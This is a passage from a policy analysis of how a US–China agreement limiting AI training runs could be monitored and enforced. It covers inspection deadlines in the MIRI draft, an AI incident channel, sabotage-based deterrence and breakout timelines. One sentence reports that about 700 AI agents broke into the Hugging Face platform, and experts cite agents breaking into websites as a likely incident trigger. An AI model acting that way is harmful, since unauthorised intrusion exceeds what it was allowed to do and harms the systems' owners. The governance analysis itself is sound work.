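Daley applies the argument to an agreement that would not limit how capable models could be. The United States and China would have to declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. Daley thinks both countries might want this if they expect AI development to continue, neither believes that a small lead would become a lasting monopoly, and the drawbacks of a sudden emergency effort to catch up would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. If a large lead is decisive and permanent, the leader has no reason to give warning.

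Cheating on a warning agreement would also be less tempting than cheating on a ban, because a state could do the same run openly. In the repeated game this lowers *T*, so slower or less reliable detection would still deter cheating. However, the conditions exclude the case where warning would matter most, when one completed run could give a state an irreversible advantage. A warning agreement could prevent a panic between two closely matched states, but it could not protect a state from a rival that expected to win outright.

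### Would narrower data or joint trials break the loop?

Daley's first remedy is that a monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. He calls this filterability. The proposal develops an idea from *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), which judges monitoring technology partly by whether it allows "demonstrable control over information".

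The INF factory sensor suggests that collecting narrower data can make an agreement acceptable. Researchers have begun to design AI monitoring with the same aim. The network taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose would produce raw evidence of how a site used its chips, without requiring a processor that both sides trust. Scher counts lost privacy as a drawback when ranking ways to verify limits on research. But the INF sensor only had to check one thing about one object. Daley cites work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but admits that nobody has shown it would work for a whole agreement against a hostile state. Limiting the data that monitoring collects also can't control what spies learn by other means.

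Narrow data also makes false alarms harder to clear up. If a device reports only that a run was above or below the limit, an honest operator whose site is wrongly flagged can't use the report to explain the mistake. The parties could address this by widening access in stages. In the earlier example, satellites would screen all 10,000 buildings without anyone's permission, inspectors would ask for electricity records from the 104 that raised an alarm, and they would enter only the five that failed both checks. On average, they would enter one innocent site instead of 100. This protects secrets much better, but the second check takes months. It also fails if a state refuses access to its most secret sites, where it would be most likely to hide chips.

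To address doubt, Daley also proposes that independent teams test how easily a violator could evade the system, using assumptions that both sides had approved beforehand. The teams would publish the uncertainty in their findings but not instructions for evasion. American and Chinese experts would also test monitoring methods together before their governments took firm negotiating positions.

Joint technical work has helped before. In the summer of 1958, experts from East and West met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year. By late 1959, however, new American data suggested that the experts had underestimated how hard it was to tell tests from earthquakes. Burr and Montford note that the data were misleading, but the dispute over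 detection had reopened by the time that was clear.

US–Soviet talks in the 1980s also had mixed results. According to *The politics of verification* (1993), they produced new procedures and changed attitudes about Soviet compliance, but opponents of a full test ban still delayed it by presenting ordinary uncertainty as a fatal flaw. Joint trials therefore help governments that want an agreement find out whether it can work, but do little to stop a government that does not want one from finding new doubts. The trials would be more useful if both governments stated beforehand what detection rate and delay they would accept, because opponents would then have to raise the standard openly.

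Trials would also have to be quick. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that went into the monitoring system of the 1996 test-ban treaty. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a violator could match the original test run with a ninth of the computation by the end of even a two-year trial. Daley therefore proposes short rounds of tests that experts repeat and revise, starting with parallel national or unofficial exercises.

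## Adding up the delays in an AI agreement

When a sensor or a spy finds signs of a banned training run, the warning has to reach people who can act on it, and their response has to take effect before the run ends. No agreement limiting AI training exists yet. The MIRI draft describes the steps after detection in the most detail, and the United States and China have begun to set up a much simpler arrangement.

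### From alarm to inspection in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues propose that a Coalition Technical Body run the monitoring and collect reports under an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The technical body must tell these two governments everything it learns. Other members have no right to this information. The council can invite some of them to its discussions and show them secret information, but a country like Japan or Britain would depend on the United States and China for a warning, much as NATO allies depended on the United States over Russia's 9M729 missile.

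| Step | Deadline in the draft |
|---|---|
| A state registers every group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents | 120 days after the agreement starts, then updates every 90 days |
| A state announces that it will move chips | 14 days before the move |
| A state reports a planned run above 10²² FLOP | Before the run starts |
| A state that discovers a banned run reports and halts it | None |
| An accused state acknowledges a complaint | 36 hours |
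| An accused state explains itself | 5 days |
| The council approves a challenge inspection | None |
| The accused state lets the inspectors in | 24 hours after approval |
| The council rules on the violation and the penalty | None |

A party that suspects a violation tells the accused government, the head of the technical body and the council at the same time, so this step takes almost no time. The accused government then has five days to explain, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Scher and colleagues think even five days may be too long. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 10,000 chips takes three days, so it would finish before the explanation was due. However, a party can ask for a challenge inspection immediately. Once the council approves it, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it until the inspectors enter.

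The steps without deadlines are a bigger problem. A challenge inspection needs the consent of every council member, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory. The council must also be unanimous to rule that someone has broken the agreement, or to impose penalties such as extra monitoring, the surrender of chips or a call for sanctions. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. A council of two could adapt that rule by letting an inspection proceed unless both governments object. Each could then always inspect the other, up to the draft's limit of 20 inspections per country a year.

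If the council is deadlocked, any member with credible evidence of a banned project can still act alone. The draft allows it to take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing a data centre. Unless time is short, the member should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must state publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

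Scher and colleagues argue that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty allows, and that an explicit threat deters better than a vague one. But a ruling against the attacker would also need consensus, so the United States or China could block a ruling against itself. A state might break its promise not to retaliate if a data centre worth billions of dollars were bombed. Under the draft, these two governments can veto inspections but not attacks, so either might find it easier to strike a suspect site than to inspect it.

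### The US–China incident channel

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a regular US–China dialogue on AI. He also said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. In July, about 700 AI agents running on OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

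President Trump and President Xi met in Washington a few days later. Their summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). But both governments then announced in matching statements that they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The American version uses the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

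Few details have since been made public. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides also expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round of talks. By early December neither government appeared to have announced a result or a working channel.

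Trump and Xi reached one other understanding when they met in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

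The incident channel relies on self-reporting and does not verify a limit on training. Bessent described it as a way for either side to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. A government secretly training a banned model would have no reason to send such a warning. The two countries also have not agreed on a limit to verify, and Trump opposes global regulation of AI.

Experts expect the channel to cover a different kind of incident, one that a training run would not cause if it stayed inside its data centre. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

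The first delay could be between a company and its own government, which may not know what it ought to report. Triolo says that both countries would first need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments, and then an agreed threshold for telling the other side. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that neither country's current rules give an outside evaluator continuing access to a model during training.

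Once somebody else has detected a possible violation, a government could still use the channel to ask about the suspicious site and receive an answer the same day. That would speed up confirmation and help clear up false alarms, but only if the other side answers. In 1999, after American planes had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. China suspended a hotline in August 2022 because the Speaker of the US House of Representatives had visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The two governments agreed to restore it in November 2023, but used it little.

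### How long each response takes

If the explanation does not satisfy the other parties, they have to choose a response. Which response they choose matters as much as how quickly they act, because most responses do not affect a training run on chips the violator already has.

| Response | Fast case | Slow case | Effect on a run already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume one's own training | Days, with chips and staff ready (assumed) | Two months or more (assumed) | None |
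| Cut off rented computing | Hours (assumed) | Weeks, if the provider resists (assumed) | Stops it if the violator rents the chips |
| Stop chip sales | About three months, the usual time from sale to first use | Years, if the violator has a large stock (assumed) | None |
| Impose sanctions | 30 days, as in the Iran deal's snapback | Years | None |
| Sabotage or attack the site | 2–4 days after the order, with forces already in the region | Months (assumed) | Stops it if the attack succeeds |

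Resuming one's own training is the only response to a violation that needs nobody's help and harms nobody directly. It restores the balance if the danger is that a rival gets ahead, but a second run adds to the danger if the concern is a model that nobody can control. The responder also finishes later than the violator, because the violator started first.

Cutting off chips works best against a state that depends on foreign supplies and plans a long project. The United States already restricts chip sales to China without any AI agreement. On 16 November 2026 it tightened its restrictions again, including on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that already withholds most of its chips has little left to threaten to withhold. Bessent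 said that China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy because it was building up its own industry. The MIRI draft would restore some of the threat by reopening the chip trade for members, since a violator could then lose its supply again.

The fastest response would be to switch the chips off remotely. The MIRI draft lists this among the possible tools, but today's chips have no secure way to do it. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that engineers could add monitoring and control hardware to existing chips in one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Until then, the only way to stop a determined government in the middle of a training run is to damage its data centre, its power supply or its software.

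### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of such damage could restrain rivals even without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They argue that if one state tried to gain control over the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and since each state knows this, none should expect to succeed.

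The sabotage could start with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then escalate to open attacks on data centres or power plants, and finally to missile strikes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotage is easy enough that the leading AI powers already face this threat. To keep sabotage from leading to war, they propose that governments make clear in advance how they would respond to particular actions, and build data centres far from cities.

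Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, objects that rivals cannot observe each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. In the Cold War, each side could count the other's missiles and detect a launch. AI progress happens inside companies, and the chips and buildings visible from outside are an indirect sign of it. A better algorithm may leave no outward trace. A state could therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one, and the heavier spying needed to reduce these errors could provoke a crisis.

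An invented example illustrates the objection. Suppose a state has a 60 per cent chance of noticing a rival's project in time. If it notices, there is an 80 per cent chance that its leaders believe the evidence, then a 70 per cent chance that they dare to act, and then an 80 per cent chance that the sabotage works. Multiplied together, these give a 27 per cent chance of stopping the project. With the payoffs in Gan's model of a pause, deterrence requires 32 per cent, so the rival would go ahead. Raising the chance of noticing to 90 per cent would raise the chance of stopping the project to 40 per cent, enough to deter the rival. But if a successful project brought a much larger prize, such as the *T* of 101 in the repeated game, better spying alone would not be enough.

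Arnold's objection is strongest when no treaty exists. A compute threshold is easier for both sides to measure than progress, and inspectors can check it. The MIRI draft in effect combines the threat of sabotage with the monitoring required to carry it out. It cannot remove the problem that better algorithms create, and its register of the location of every large group of chips is also a list of targets. States have refused inspections before because of this kind of exposure.

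Sabotage may also delay a project without stopping it. The Stuxnet cyberattack, reportedly by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010, but Iran later expanded its enrichment. Sabotage of a training run has to come before the run ends, because the violator can copy a finished model to other sites. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so either country would probably take much longer to decide on a strike against the other than on one against Iran, if it dared to order one at all.

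### Dry tinder

A government that does not want to attack might instead keep enough chips in reserve to restart its own training quickly. The AI researcher Tom Davidson's "dry tinder" objection is that idle computing capacity also lets the other side break out quickly. Chips used to answer customers' questions are almost as dangerous, because their owner can move them to training whenever it is willing to cut service to customers.

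Suppose two states each need a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP to gain an advantage, and each takes 14 days to notice a violation, confirm it and decide to respond. If both already have 100,000 chips installed, the violator finishes on day 29. The other state starts on day 14 and finishes on day 43. If both have the chips but first have to build a data centre, which has so far taken at least four months, the violator finishes on about day 149 and the other state on about day 163.

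The violator is 14 days ahead in both cases, so the reserve does not narrow the gap. But after the decision on day 14, the other state has only 15 days to stop the run by other means if the chips are ready, compared with 135 days if they are not. Ready chips therefore help a state that can accept finishing two weeks late, but hurt one that must prevent the first run from finishing.

Short of scrapping the chips, states could limit how many the world makes each year, as the MIRI draft allows. They could also keep their spare chips disconnected at storage sites that both sides guard, where reconnecting them would take several weeks of visible work. Each side would then have a reserve that it could not use without giving the other notice.

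### Three timelines

The next table adds up the delays for three violations. In each, the violator uses 100,000 H100-equivalents for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes 29 days. In the first, a state takes a year to build a hidden site for the chips, and its breakout time starts when construction begins. In the second, it uses a declared data centre while inspectors are still there. In the third, it expels the inspectors and openly starts the run on the same day.

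In every case the chips are already in place when the run begins, so the response is to disable them by sabotage or attack. Figures are in days. "S" marks a figure that comes from a source or follows from sourced figures, "A" an assumption, and "S/A" a mixture. The zeros follow from the cases.

| Delay | Hidden site, fast | Hidden site, slow | Declared site, fast | Declared site, slow | Open withdrawal, fast | Open withdrawal, slow |
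|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal appears | 60 (A) | 275 (S/A) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone notices | 3 (S) | 60 (A) | 1 (S) | 45 (S) | 0 | 0 |
| Analysts confirm | 9 (S/A) | 60 (A) | 1 (A) | 9 (S/A) | 0 | 0 |
| Other parties hear | 1 (A) | 30 (A) | 0 | 1 (A) | 0 | 0 |
| They decide | 7 (A) | 30 (S) | 7 (A) | 30 (S) | 7 (A) | 30 (S) |
| Response takes effect | 4 (S) | 60 (A) | 4 (S) | 60 (A) | 4 (S) | 60 (A) |
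| **Total** | **84** | **515** | **13** | **145** | **11** | **90** |
| **Breakout time** | **394 (S/A)** | **394 (S/A)** | **29 (S)** | **29 (S)** | **29 (S)** | **29 (S)** |
| **Result** | **310 to spare** | **121 too late** | **16 to spare** | **116 too late** | **18 to spare** | **61 too late** |

The nine days for confirmation consist of five days for an explanation and one day for access, both from the MIRI draft, plus an assumed three days for the inspection. They don't include any delay in the council. The slow decision time is the 30-day period of the Iran snapback, which is optimistic because the governments concerned took years to start that process. Delays could therefore be longer than those in the slow columns. The four days for a fast response are based on the American and Israeli forces near Iran.

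For the hidden site, the slowest step is the wait for a recognisable signal, which takes up more than half the total in both columns. The slow figure assumes that nobody can tell the building from a warehouse until its cooling equipment arrives, about three months before it opens. If chip tracking or a whistleblower revealed the project on day 60, the total would fall from 515 days to 300, leaving 94 days to spare even if every other step were slow. Money spent on tracking chips would therefore achieve more here than money spent on faster inspections.

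Quick construction removes much of this margin. If the violator built the site in four months, its breakout time would be about 149 days. If the cooling equipment appeared on day 90 and every later step was fast, the response would take effect on day 114, with 35 days to spare. A slow decision alone would use up 23 of those days.

In the declared data centre, the slowest step is the decision in the fast column and the response in the slow column. The second slowest step in the slow column is discovering the run, which takes inspectors 45 days on average if they visit every three months. No single improvement would make the slow case fast enough. The parties would need live power meters, a decision within a week and a response prepared in advance, which together would cut the total to 22 days.

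The parties could save most of the decision time by agreeing beforehand that an operator must pause any work that sets off an alarm until inspectors have cleared it. The MIRI draft gives the technical body a similar power over declared training. Alarms would have to be rare for this to work. In the simulations by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, a meter wrongly flagged 1 per cent of five-minute periods, or about three false alarms a day at every site. Pausing the site each time would be intolerable, so the rule should apply only when several hours of readings point to training. An automatic pause also depends on the operator obeying, and if the operator refuses, the case becomes an open withdrawal.

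When a party withdraws openly, there is nothing to detect, so better monitoring cannot help. The decision is again the slowest step in the fast case, and preparing the response is the slowest in the slow case. Preparing forces in advance would reduce the total delay in the slow case from 90 days to 34, which is still five days too late, so the parties would also have to settle in advance what they would do.

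A notice period would help only against a government that respects it. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or destroy its large groups of chips. A state that complied would have almost no means of breaking out once it left. But a government that wants to train a banned model is unlikely to give up the chips it needs, so these terms could encourage it to leave without notice.

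Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft. The parties could keep important chips in third countries, give each other switches that permanently disable the other's data centres, or fit new chips with locks that need regular approval from several governments. Suppose each approval lasted a week. If a government expelled the inspectors, the others could shut down its chips without an attack by refusing to renew approval. The chips would stop within seven days, 22 days before the run could finish.

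These locks would have to withstand tampering by the chips' owner, which no current chip can do. They would also let each government shut down much of its rival's economy during an unrelated dispute.

The low limit in the MIRI draft is harder to protect. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes seven hours on 100,000 chips, which is too short for any response in the table in either the declared-site or the open-withdrawal case. The weekly lock would also be too slow. The smaller run barely shortens the breakout time for the hidden site, because nearly all of that time is spent on construction. Timely warning of a small run on declared chips is possible only if something slows the run, such as very slow connections between small groups of chips.
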